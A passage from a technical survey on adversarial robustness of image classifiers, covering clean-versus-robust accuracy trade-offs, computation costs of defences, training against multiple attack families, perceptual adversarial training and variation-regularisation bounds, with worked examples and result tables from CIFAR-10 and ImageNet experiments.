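That paper also reports that training on adversarial examples can raise clean accuracy. Networks often rescale their internal values using averages over each batch, and adversarial images have different averages from clean ones. When the networks rescaled values separately for the two kinds of image, clean accuracy rose on every ResNet. Part of the usual loss therefore comes from mixing the two kinds of data. But the aim was better clean accuracy, so the result doesn't show that one network can have both that accuracy and strong robustness.

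More training data has improved both clean and robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model has 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which was tested against a weaker attack. The best undefended models are close to 100% on clean images. Pan and Yao caution that very large generated datasets may make training and test images less distinct and make robustness look better than it is. Better training losses can also help. *TASER* (2026) adds a smoothness penalty to five forms of adversarial training, which raises robustness by 6.3 points on average and lowers clean accuracy by half a point.

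Whether the trade-off is inherent depends on the data and the perturbation set. Suppose an input has two yes-or-no features. The first matches the label 90% of the time, and the attacker can't change it. The second matches 99% of the time, but the attacker can flip it. A classifier that uses only the� first feature has 90% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the second has 99% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. No classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy, however much data it trains on, because the attacker can reverse any decision that relies on the second feature.

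Most photographs at a budget of 8/255 are probably not like this, since people recognise most of the altered images and nearly all of the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images at 90.5%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that people would correctly classify every image the model did, and because the attack targeted the model rather than human vision. It still suggests that current networks lose more clean accuracy than they have to. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) provides similar evidence from a simplified model and small experiments, in which more training data reduced both clean and robust error.

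### Paying during training or at every query

Some attack-agnostic defences move the extra computation from training to inference. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote, and purification uses a generative model to clean each input before classification. An adversarially trained network uses the same amount of computation per query as an ordinary one.

A worked example shows how the number of queries affects the total. The unit is one forward pass through the classifier, and the assumptions are:

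- Every defence uses the same classifier, trained once on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, with no tuning runs.
- An ordinary update costs 3 passes per image, ten-step PGD training costs 23, and the worst of three families costs 66.
- Smoothing trains at the ordinary cost and uses 1,000 noisy copies per query.
- Purification uses a ready-made generative model at no training cost. It runs for 100 steps per query, each as expensive as five passes through the classifier.

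| Defence | Training | One million queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 million | 1 million | 16 million |
| PGD, one family | 115 million | 1 million | 116 million |
| PGD, worst of three families | 330 million | 1 million | 331 million |
| Purification | 15 million | 501 million | 516 million |
| Smoothing | 15 million | 1,000 million | 1,015 million |

Single-family PGD training takes less total computation than smoothing after about 100,000 queries, and less than purification after 200,000. Over a million queries, the defender could train from scratch eight times, perhaps to add newly discovered attacks, and still use less computation than smoothing. Smoothing and purification, which add computation to each query, use less in total when a model answers few queries.

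The ranking depends on the assumptions. If purification needed only 10 steps, its total would fall to 66 million, below PGD's. The best CIFAR-10 training recipes also require far more computation than this example assumes. Training Bartoldson and colleagues' best model took 13.5 billion passes (27 for each of 500 million images), enough for 13.5 million smoothed queries on the same network. The totals compare only computation, although the defences protect against different things.

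*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation at inference can greatly improve robustness in models that take images and text, but only if training has made them able to follow security instructions on attacked inputs.

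## Widening the assumption and updating it later

A defender who is unsure which attack to expect can train on several attack families or on one broader perturbation set. The defender can also defend against today's attacks and update the model when a new one appears. All three options still rely on an assumption about the attacker, but the first two widen it and the third makes it easier to change.

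### Training on several attack families

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed two ways to train on a list of attacks. Both run every attack on the list against each training image. The average strategy trains the network on all the altered images, while the maximum strategy trains it only on the one with the highest loss. If three attacks produce losses of 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1, the average strategy trains the network to lower their mean, 1.13. The maximum strategy trains it to lower only the 2.1, which suits a defender who cares about union accuracy.

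In both strategies each attack runs from start to finish without using what the others have found. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined them into a single attack called multi steepest descent (MSD). It covers the L-infinity, L2 and L1 balls, where an L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all values. Each step of the attack works as follows:

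1. Starting from the current perturbation, take one step suited to each of the three norms.
2. Project each result back into its own ball.
3. Compute the loss at all three points, keep the one with the highest loss, and start the next step there.

The attack can therefore switch norms as it runs, but its final perturbation always lies inside one of the three balls. It searches the same union of perturbation sets as the maximum strategy and should find worse cases than that strategy does.

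*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) later tested the same methods on a larger network with a smaller L1 budget. The table gives union accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the three norms.

| Training | Maini and colleagues | Madaan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 15.6% | 25.6% |
| L2 only | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Average strategy | 40.6% | 34.1% |
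| Maximum strategy | 34.9% | 39.7% |
| MSD | 47.0% | 42.7% |

Training on all three norms helps, and MSD does best in both experiments, although its lead over the next method shrinks from 6.4 points to 3.0. The average and maximum strategies rank in opposite order in the two experiments, so it's hard to recommend one over the other. Both also seem harder to tune than MSD. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Maini and colleagues found that only 10% of the settings they tried for the maximum strategy gave more than 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%.

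The extra coverage only slightly reduced robustness to any single norm. MSD kept 48.0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, compared with 50.7% for the network trained on L-infinity alone.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, give each goal its own network instead of asking one network to learn them all. One copy might train on L-infinity attacks, another on L2 attacks and a third on clean images. A global network follows a weighted average of their weights. With two copies, each training step updates it by

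θ_global ← 0.999 θ_global + 0.001 [ γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂ ]

where γ sets the balance between the two. After an initial period, the procedure regularly copies the global weights back into the separate networks, so they don't drift too far apart to be averaged. Wang and colleagues report better trade-offs between the norms, and between clean and robust accuracy, than earlier methods achieved. But the defender must still choose the list of norms before training starts.

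### When robustness to one attack excludes another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some data, no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once, however well it is trained. Their example has two labels, +1 and −1, which are equally likely. Each input contains one strong feature and many weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals the label y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- The d weak features x₁, …, x_d each follow a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

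A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but many weak features together can predict it very well. If p₀ is 0.95, d is 10,000 and α is 3, then η is 0.03. A classifier that uses the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 or −300, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time.

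An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, or 0.06, can move every weak feature by that amount, which shifts their sum by 600. This attacker can't do much to x₀, which would have to move by 2 to flip. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can flip x₀ but can shift the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

| Classifier | Accuracy under the L-infinity attack | Accuracy under the L1 attack |
|---|---|---|
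| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% |

By the theorem, no classifier can average more than 50% across the two accuracies at these budgets, however it combines the features. Always answering +1 would also average 50%.

The proof compares two altered inputs. The first is labelled +1, and the L-infinity attacker lowers each of its weak features by 2η, so they look like those of a −1 input while the strong feature still looks like that of a +1 input. The second is labelled −1, and the L1 attacker flips its strong feature, so it too has a strong feature that looks like +1 and weak features that look like −1.

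The two altered inputs follow the same distribution, so the classifier outputs +1 equally often on both, although +1 is correct for only one of them. The same argument applies with the labels swapped, so the accuracies under these two attacks always add up to 100%. Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower the total.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity attacks combined with small rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring every position where the strong feature might land, but it then has to rely on the weak features, which the L-infinity attacker controls.

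The result depends on the attackers' budgets. If the L-infinity attacker in the example had a budget of 0.015 instead of 0.06, the sum of the weak features would still have a mean of 150 after the attack. A classifier using the sum would keep about 93% accuracy under that attack and 99.9% under the L1 attack. The theorem therefore shows that two kinds of robustness *can* exclude each other when each attacker can reverse all the evidence the other leaves intact.

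### How large the conflict is on images

Nobody has shown that natural images divide so neatly into features. Tramèr and Boneh themselves describe their distributions as much simpler than real data, and their CIFAR-10 results show a much milder conflict. They trained one network on L-infinity attacks at 4/255, another on L1 attacks, and a third on both with the maximum strategy:

| Training | L-infinity attacks | L1 attacks | Union |
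|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, maximum strategy | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If there were no conflict, a single network could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The network trained on both attacks fell 5.1 points short. It fit both attacks with 100% accuracy on its training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. That suggests more training data might reduce the shortfall, although the network may have just memorised the training set.

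The shortfall was much larger on MNIST. The specialists had 91.1% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, while the best network trained on all three had a union accuracy of 52.4%. Part of the reason was gradient masking. The L-infinity-trained network learned filters that ignore pixel values below 0.3, the L-infinity budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an L1 or L2 attacker could gain a lot by raising a few of them above 0.3, but the gradient at 0 doesn't reveal this. The network had 78.1% accuracy against L2 attacks with PGD, but only 14.0% against an attack that doesn't use gradients.

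Networks trained on all three norms learned the same trick. Training on an attack family therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to it, because PGD may be too weak to find the worst cases during training.

An attacker can also combine the families on the list. Tramèr and Boneh used part of the perturbation budget for a rotation and shift, and the rest for L-infinity noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both families had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of them for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Each component was weaker than the version used in training, but the mixture was in neither of the two perturbation sets.

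### One ball in a perceptual distance

Instead of adding more families to the list, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover every change that people wouldn't notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network represents two images. The procedure passes both images through the network, normalises the internal values from each layer, and joins them into one long vector φ for each image. The perturbation set is then

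S(x) = { x′ : ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε }

Perceptual adversarial training searches this set for the image with the highest loss and trains on it. Projecting an image back into the set is difficult, because a network determines its boundary. The training attack therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss it tries to raise:

L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with the distance outside it. The network that measures the distance can be fixed, such as the early image classifier AlexNet, or it can be the network being trained. If it is the network being trained, the definition of the perturbation set changes as the network learns.

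To check LPIPS distance against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack. The average LPIPS distance for an attack, measured with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change.

They then tested networks on ImageNet-100 against five attacks that were not used in perceptual training. The table's "specialist" column gives the accuracy of a network trained on that row's attack. The perceptual column gives the accuracy for the version of perceptual training in which the network measures distance with its own representation.

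| Test attack | L2 training | Specialist | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 46.1% | 55.7% | 45.0% |
| L2 | 41.0% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 56.6% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| Warping | 22.8% | 65.3% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 31.2% | 69.3% | 45.1% |
| Union of all five | 12.3% | n/a | 32.5% |

Perceptual training raised union accuracy by 20 points over L2 training, and clean accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 72.6%. The improvement came from higher accuracy against the warping and recolouring attacks. Against the other three attacks, perceptual training did slightly worse than L2 training, and every specialist did better on its own attack.

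On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues also compared perceptual training with the maximum strategy trained on all four test attacks. The maximum strategy reached 21.4% union accuracy and 84.0% clean accuracy. Perceptual training with the network's own representation reached 21.9% and 82.4% in a quarter of the training time, without training on any of the four attacks. Using AlexNet for the distance raised union accuracy to 27.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 71.6%.

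Perceptual adversarial training is attack-agnostic only in the sense that the defender doesn't need a list of attack families. The defender still chooses a distance, a budget and a training attack, so the method is better described as making a larger assumption. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 or warping attacks were also vulnerable to their perceptual attack, which explains why training on it helps against the others. The assumption still excludes changes that people can see, such as a patch stuck on an object, even when the object is easy to recognise.

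Many of the ImageNet-UA attacks are visible in this way, including the snowflakes and the coloured polygons. The gain there was much smaller. Kaufmann and colleagues report that perceptual training raised UA2 from 22.6 to 26.2.

The networks are also weak against attacks that use the full width of the assumed perturbation set. A stronger version of the perceptual attack left the best ImageNet-100 network with 2.4% accuracy and the best CIFAR-10 network with 9.8%. Widening the set did make the networks more robust to several narrower attacks.

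### Learning what noise to add

Madaan and colleagues tried to get more from a short list of attacks by training a second network, the noise generator, alongside the classifier. Each update has four stages:

1. Pick one attack at random from the list and use it to alter the batch.
2. Let the generator add noise to the clean images, and update a temporary copy of the classifier on the noisy images.
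3. Adjust the generator so that this temporary classifier does better on the attacked images.
4. Update the real classifier on the attacked images, with a penalty if its outputs differ between the clean, noisy and attacked versions of an image.

The generator therefore learns noise that helps the classifier resist attacks, whether or not the noise resembles an attack. Picking a single attack for each batch also shortens training, which took 8.4 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.7 for MSD.

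The method's average accuracy over the three norms was 57.2%, against 54.1% for the best rival, but its union accuracy was 41.4%, slightly below MSD's 42.7%. Most of the gain in union accuracy came from the consistency penalty, not from the learned noise:

| Version | Union accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of attack | 35.0% | 54.6% |
| With the penalty and random noise | 40.6% | 55.4% |
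| With the penalty and learned noise | 41.4% | 57.2% |

Choosing at random probably works here because the three norms are fairly closely related. When Laidlaw and colleagues chose at random among L-infinity, L2, warping and recolouring attacks, union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.7%, compared with 21.4% for the maximum strategy.

The noise generator's large reported gain on unforeseen attacks depends on the baseline. Kaufmann and colleagues say that it raised UA2 on CIFAR-10 from 21.4 to 51.1, but the baseline of 21.4 matches their very lightly trained L2 network. Against their two stronger L2 networks, the gain would be about 5 points or nothing.

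Madaan and colleagues' own test on spatial attacks, a family none of the networks had trained on, also gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, training with the noise generator gave 52.4% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for the maximum strategy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the noise generator gave 65.0%, compared with 58.7% for the best other method.

### Adding an attack after it appears

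When Madaan and colleagues included the spatial attack in training, accuracy against it rose from 52.4% to 68.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.0% to 83.0% on SVHN. They report that robustness to attacks in the original three norms stayed similar. A defender who learns about a new attack can therefore gain a lot by training on it, apparently without losing much robustness to other attacks. However, this experiment trained on all the attacks together rather than updating a model already in use.

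The obvious way to update a deployed model is fine-tuning, which starts from its current weights and continues adversarial training with the new attack. This should take less computation than starting again, but the model may lose robustness to the old attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much there is to lose:

| Training | L-infinity attacks | Warping |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 49.0% | 4.8% |
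| Warping only | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Four families, average strategy | 39.9% | 20.3% |
| Four families, maximum strategy | 25.7% | 40.0% |

Suppose the deployed model is the L-infinity network and warping is the new attack. If the defender fine-tuned it on warping alone for long enough, it might come to resemble the model in the second row, with almost no robustness to L-infinity attacks. A short update would probably lose less of that robustness. Continuing to train on the old attacks should also help, but the last two rows suggest that the defender would still have to choose how much L-infinity robustness to give up.

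### The case for fast recovery

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers should design defences with such updates in mind. Their starting point is MultiRobustBench, where every model did very badly against at least one attack. If attackers keep inventing new families, a single fixed model is unlikely to resist them all, so the defender also needs a quick way to recover. They call this property adversarial resilience and define it with four conditions:

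- The model's error on attacks it already knew stays below a limit δₖ.
- When a new attack appears, the error on it stays below a looser limit δᵤ.
- Within a time Δt of the new attack's appearance, an updated model brings that error below δₖ as well.
- The error on clean inputs stays below a limit of its own throughout.

The first condition rules out an update that makes the model lose its robustness to the old attacks. The third includes recovery time in the definition, whereas ordinary robust accuracy measures a model only once.

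Dai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem. In the easier one, which they call continual adaptive robustness, the defender learns how the new attack works and can generate fresh examples of it. In the harder one, the defender sees only the altered inputs that attackers have submitted. Adversarial training is less suited to the harder version, because those inputs were made to fool the model's old weights and the defender may not know the perturbation set well enough to search it for new examples.

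One objection to updating later is that the update comes too late for the first victims. The definition addresses this by requiring some robustness to new attacks from the start, but it allows a higher error until the update. Whether that is a good trade depends on how long the attack continues and how much harm a single success can do.

Suppose attackers use one new attack to submit 1,000 altered inputs a day for 30 days. Model A misclassifies 70% of them on the first day and 20% after an update that night. Model B misclassifies 50% for the first ten days and 20% after that. Model A makes 700 + 29 × 200 = 6,500 errors, and Model B makes 10 × 500 + 20 × 200 = 9,000. Model A makes fewer errors overall because it recovers faster, although it misclassifies 200 more inputs on the first day. That would be acceptable for a spam filter. If one successful attack could cause a crash or expose a company's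 data, the defender should prefer Model B, because a later update can't undo the damage.

Fast recovery also helps less if attackers change methods quickly. If they switched to a new family every five days, Model A would make 9,000 errors over the month and Model B 15,000, because Model B would never finish an update in time. If they switched every day, Model A's updates would also arrive too late, and it would make 21,000 errors while Model B would still make 15,000. Attackers can also delay updates by hiding their successes, since a defender can't begin an update before noticing the attack.

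## When robustness carries over to a new attack

How much robustness carries over to an attack that a model never trained on varies. In the ImageNet-UA experiments, L2 training protected well against L-infinity attacks, but the L-infinity network of Laidlaw and colleagues kept only 4.8% accuracy against warping. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* offers a partial explanation. Its central theorem is that a new attack can raise a model's loss only slightly if it cannot change the model's representation much.

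A defender can't measure this distance for an attack nobody has seen, so the theory is useful only if the distance for the known attack also limits the distance for the new one.

### Variation

Variation measures how far apart an attacker can push two altered versions of the same input, as the encoder h represents them. For each input x, take the two members of the perturbation set N(x) whose representations are furthest apart, and average that distance over the data:

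V(h, N) = average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′, x″ in N(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The label y doesn't affect the result. For example, suppose the encoder computes 2x₁ − x₂, the score of the earlier linear classifier without its constant. In an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, the two versions of an input whose representations are furthest apart are those shifted by (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). Their representations differ by 0.6 for every input, so the variation is 0.6. In an L2 ball of the same radius, the variation is 0.2 × √5, or about 0.45.

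### From variation to a bound on the loss

Suppose the attacker's set T(x) contains the defender's set S(x) and more, so the adversary is unforeseen in the strict sense. The proof requires two smoothness conditions. The loss may change by at most ρd when the network's output moves by a distance d, and the output of the classifier g may move by at most κd when the representation moves by d, where ρ and κ are Lipschitz constants.

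The proof then limits the extra loss L_T(f) − L_S(f) in five steps:

1. By definition, the extra loss is the average difference between the highest loss in T(x) and the highest loss in S(x).
2. Replacing the highest loss in S(x) with the loss at some other member of S(x) can't make the difference smaller. The extra loss is therefore at most the largest difference in loss between any x′ in T(x) and any x″ in S(x), averaged over the data.
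3. The first smoothness condition limits that difference to ρ‖f(x′) − f(x″)‖₂.
4. Since f(x) = g(h(x)), the second condition limits it to ρκ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂.
5. Both points lie in T(x), because T(x) contains S(x), so the average distance between them is at most V(h, T).

The result is

L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) + ρκ V(h, T)

For cross-entropy, ρ is √2. If h covers the whole network up to its class scores, g does nothing and κ is 1. A network with a source loss of 0.5 and a target variation of 0.2 then has a target loss of at most 0.5 + √2 × 1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.78.

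The source loss has to be low as well as the variation, because a network that gives every image the same representation has zero variation but cannot classify anything.

Steps 2 and 5 also loosen the bound considerably. If the attacker can do nothing new, so that T equals S, the extra loss is zero, but the bound is still ρκV(h, S). Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove a tighter version that uses the distance from each point in T(x) to the nearest point in S(x), again measured in the representation. When an L2 ball grows from radius 0.5 to 1 and the encoder is linear, this distance is a quarter of the variation. Calculating it still requires knowing T.

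### Expansion functions

An expansion function s links the variation a defender can measure to the variation that matters. It must satisfy

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every encoder h that the defender might train. It must also increase with its input, never fall below it, and approach zero as the input does. If such a function exists, then

L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) + ρκ s(V(h, S))

and a defender who knows s can estimate everything on the right from the source set alone.

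Sometimes no expansion function exists. In ordinary training, the source set contains only the clean input, so every encoder has zero source variation, even one whose output changes greatly when an attacker alters the input. An expansion function must return zero when the source variation is zero, so it cannot bound that encoder's target variation. In this setting, an expansion function exists only for a class of encoders with constant outputs, which are useless for classification.

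The same problem can arise with a larger source set. Suppose the defender's set allows changes only to the first input value, but the attacker can also change the second. An encoder that depends only on the second value has zero source variation, but its target variation can be arbitrarily large. Training on the source set does not rule out that encoder.

### The linear case

For a linear encoder h(x) = Wx, we can calculate the expansion function directly. The largest singular value of W, written σ, is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. Two points in an L2 ball of radius e are at most 2e apart, so

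V(h, L2 ball of radius e) = 2eσ

Doubling the radius doubles the variation, and the expansion function is s(v) = 2v.

If the new attack uses a different norm, the defender must first find a ball in the original norm that contains it. Suppose a defender trains on CIFAR-10 in an L2 ball of radius 0.5, where the variation is σ, and the attacker can also use an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives the L2 distance of about 1.74 found earlier, so the attacker's whole set fits inside an L2 ball of that radius. The target variation is therefore at most (1.74/0.5)σ, or about 3.5 times the source variation.

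Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove that any linear encoder has a straight-line expansion function from one such ball to its union with another, provided the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of W is limited. The calculation above doesn't need that limit, because the variation over an L2 ball depends only on the largest singular value.

### Slopes measured on ResNet-18

Deep networks aren't linear, so the paper estimates their expansion functions from experiments. For each training attack, it measures source and target variation on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 from 15 training runs on CIFAR-10. It then draws the shallowest straight line through the origin that lies above every point. The linear column in the table uses the same kind of calculation as above.

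| Source | Target | Slope for a linear encoder | Slope fitted to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 2 | 1.14 |
| L2, 0.5 | Union with L-infinity, 8/255 | At most 3.5 | 16.12 |
| L2, 0.5 | Warping | n/a | 14.32 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | 2 | 1.72 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Union with L2, 0.5 | At most 15.9 | 1.00 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Warping | n/a | 1.29 |

No linear encoder could produce the slope of 16.12, so in at least some of these networks the representation must change much faster outside the L2 ball than inside it. This makes sense, because adversarial training lowers the loss inside the ball and does not directly constrain the network elsewhere. Low variation over the source set is therefore much weaker evidence about a new attack than it would be for a linear model.

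The slope of 1.14, by contrast, looks too low. One L2-trained network in the paper has a source loss of 0.85 and a source variation of 0.20. With a slope of 1.14, its loss at radius 1 should be at most 1.16, but the measured loss was 1.51. The theorem rules this out, so at least one of the measurements must be wrong. If the source loss is right, the target variation must be at least (1.51 − 0.85)/√2 ≈ 0.47, which is 2.3 times the source variation.

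The most likely explanation is that gradient ascent didn't find the two furthest points in the larger ball. In training, the search took ten steps of 0.075. If the measurements used the same settings, each point could move only about 0.75, which may be too little in a ball of radius 1. In any case, the line is an estimate based on 315 measured points, and another network could lie above it.

Most of the other estimated bounds are far above the measured loss. For an L2-trained network under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, the estimated bound on the loss is 18.52 and the measured loss is 2.65. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so a bound of 18.52 doesn't rule out complete failure. Lower variation reduces the bound to 5.38 in a second network, where the measured loss is 1.77.

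Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal acknowledge that the bounds can be quite loose and may predict the loss under a new attack poorly, and that nobody knows whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general. The theory is better seen as a reason to try lowering the variation than as a guarantee about the result.

### Adding variation to the training loss

Variation regularisation adds the source variation to the loss that adversarial training minimises:

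minimise over f the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · maximum over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each batch, training works as follows:

1. Run PGD to find the altered input with the highest loss.
2. Place two more copies of the input at different random points in S(x).
3. Compute the distance between their representations, move both copies a small step in the direction that increases it, and project them back into S(x). Repeat this for a set number of rounds.
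4. Update the weights to lower the loss from step 1 plus λ times the final distance.

The copies need different starting points because the distance between two identical copies is zero and there is no useful gradient. The method uses only the source attack, so it needs no example of the new attack. It still assumes a shape and size for the source set.

The extra search can make training take up to three times as much computation as adversarial training, but the search can be made much shorter. With one step for each search, L2 training with the penalty reached 10.09% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary ten-step training reached 0.33%. The one-step version also needs less computation, about 15 units per image compared with 23, counting each forward pass as one unit. Using one step doesn't work well for L-infinity training, where one-step adversarial training is itself too weak.

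### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments compare networks with and without the penalty. To keep each test set larger than the source set, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal combine every new attack with the training attack, and an image counts as correct only if it survives both. These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Test | L2 training | L2 with penalty (λ = 1) | L-infinity training | L-infinity with penalty (λ = 0.5) |
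|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.49% | 85.21% | 82.83% | 72.91% |
| Training attack | 66.65% | 67.38% | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| L-infinity, 12/255 | 6.44% | 13.43% | 28.09% | 33.69% |
| L2, 1 | 34.72% | 40.74% | 24.94% | 24.38% |
| Spatial warping | 0.76% | 34.40% | 4.38% | 18.62% |
| Union of all attacks | 0.33% | 11.77% | 2.48% | 12.59% |

The largest gain is against warping, which neither network was trained on. Robustness to the training attack also rises slightly, so the gain doesn't come from weaker protection against that attack. But an attacker who can choose among the attacks still succeeds on almost nine in ten images.

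The union also includes a recolouring attack, which the table leaves out because the paper's figures for it conflict. The penalised L2 network scores 67.30% when it must classify each image correctly under both recolouring and the training attack, but 60.07% under recolouring alone, even though adding an attack can't raise accuracy. The figures for warping conflict in the same way, at 34.40% and 32.15%, but the discrepancy is much smaller than the gain from the penalty.

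Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the gains against L2 and L-infinity attacks, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found no errors that AutoAttack's other attacks had missed. That check didn't cover warping, so a stronger search could still lower the 34.40% figure.

L-infinity training gives up much more clean accuracy for its gain, losing about ten points. A weaker penalty offers a better trade-off. At λ = 0.3, clean accuracy is 79.36% and union accuracy is 8.28%. Raising λ to 0.5 adds 4.3 points of union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 6.5 points.

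The penalty improves overall accuracy only if attacks are frequent enough. If every attacker uses the most effective listed attack on each image, the penalty helps the L2 network when attackers alter more than about 22% of inputs, and the L-infinity network at λ = 0.5 when they alter more than about 50%.

The gains also depend on the data. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty raised the union accuracy of an L-infinity network from 25.68% to 31.82% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised the union accuracy of an L2 network by only 2.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points.

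The source set still matters a great deal. When the networks trained on recolouring instead, the penalty raised accuracy against L2 attacks at 0.5 from 3.07% to 20.03%, but accuracy against warping only from 0.00% to 0.20%. This is what we'd expect if low variation under recolouring barely limits variation under warping.

When the test attacks are known in advance, training on them usually works better than using the penalty. A ResNet-18 trained on all four test attacks with the maximum strategy had a union accuracy of 27.23%, compared with 11.27% for the penalised L2 network. The network trained on all four attacks had lower clean accuracy, at 77.81%. The order reversed for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, where the maximum strategy reached 4.98% and L-infinity training with the penalty reached 13.26%. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal suggest that the maximum strategy may have needed more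 than the 100 training epochs they used.

### Combining the penalty with perceptual training

The penalty also works with perceptual adversarial training, which searches for adversarial examples within a set estimated perceptual distance of the original image. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The union covers L-infinity, L2, warping and recolouring attacks, and the last column gives results for a strong perceptual attack of radius 0.5.

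| Training radius | λ | Clean | Warping | Union | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

At radius 1, the penalty hardly changes union accuracy, perhaps because the larger source set already covers much of what the test attacks do. At radius 0.5, the penalty brings union accuracy close to its level at radius 1, and clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher than with plain training at radius 1. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a defender who cares about accuracy on ordinary images.

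The improvement at radius 0.5 came with a drop in accuracy from 38.8% to 31.4% against L-infinity attacks and from 44.3% to 37.1% against L2 attacks. The improvement is also sensitive to λ, since a penalty half as strong gave a union accuracy of only 3.7%.

### A bound for any two attacks

The 2022 theorem requires the new set to contain the old one, which excludes many realistic pairs, such as an L2 ball and a set of warped images. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, remove this requirement by comparing each altered input with the clean one. Let r₁(x) be the furthest that one attack can move the network's class scores from their clean values, and r₂(x) the furthest that another attack can. With high probability over a sample of n inputs,

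L₁(f) − L₂(f) ≤ ρ · average over the sample of [ r₁(x) + r₂(x) ] + D

where D allows for sampling error and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The clean input connects the two attacks. If neither can move the scores far from the clean values, they can't produce very different losses.

The new bound covers more cases but still needs something like an expansion function. Training can directly lower only one of the two distances. The other is the distance for the unknown attack, and a defender has to hope that it falls as well.

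The theorem suggests a new, simpler penalty on the distance between an input's altered and clean scores. If r is the largest such distance for an input, the largest distance between the scores of any two altered versions is between r and 2r, so the new penalty measures much the same thing as a penalty on the distance between two altered versions. It requires altering only one copy of the input instead of two.

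Dai and colleagues tested both on a WideResNet-28-10 trained on L2 attacks. They also tested two penalties that take less compute and measure how much random noise changes the model's scores. The 12 test attacks include the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA.

| Penalty | Clean | L2 (known) | Average of 12 attacks | Union of 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.08% | 70.02% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
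| Variation | 89.99% | 70.38% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| Distance from clean scores | 89.57% | 70.29% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
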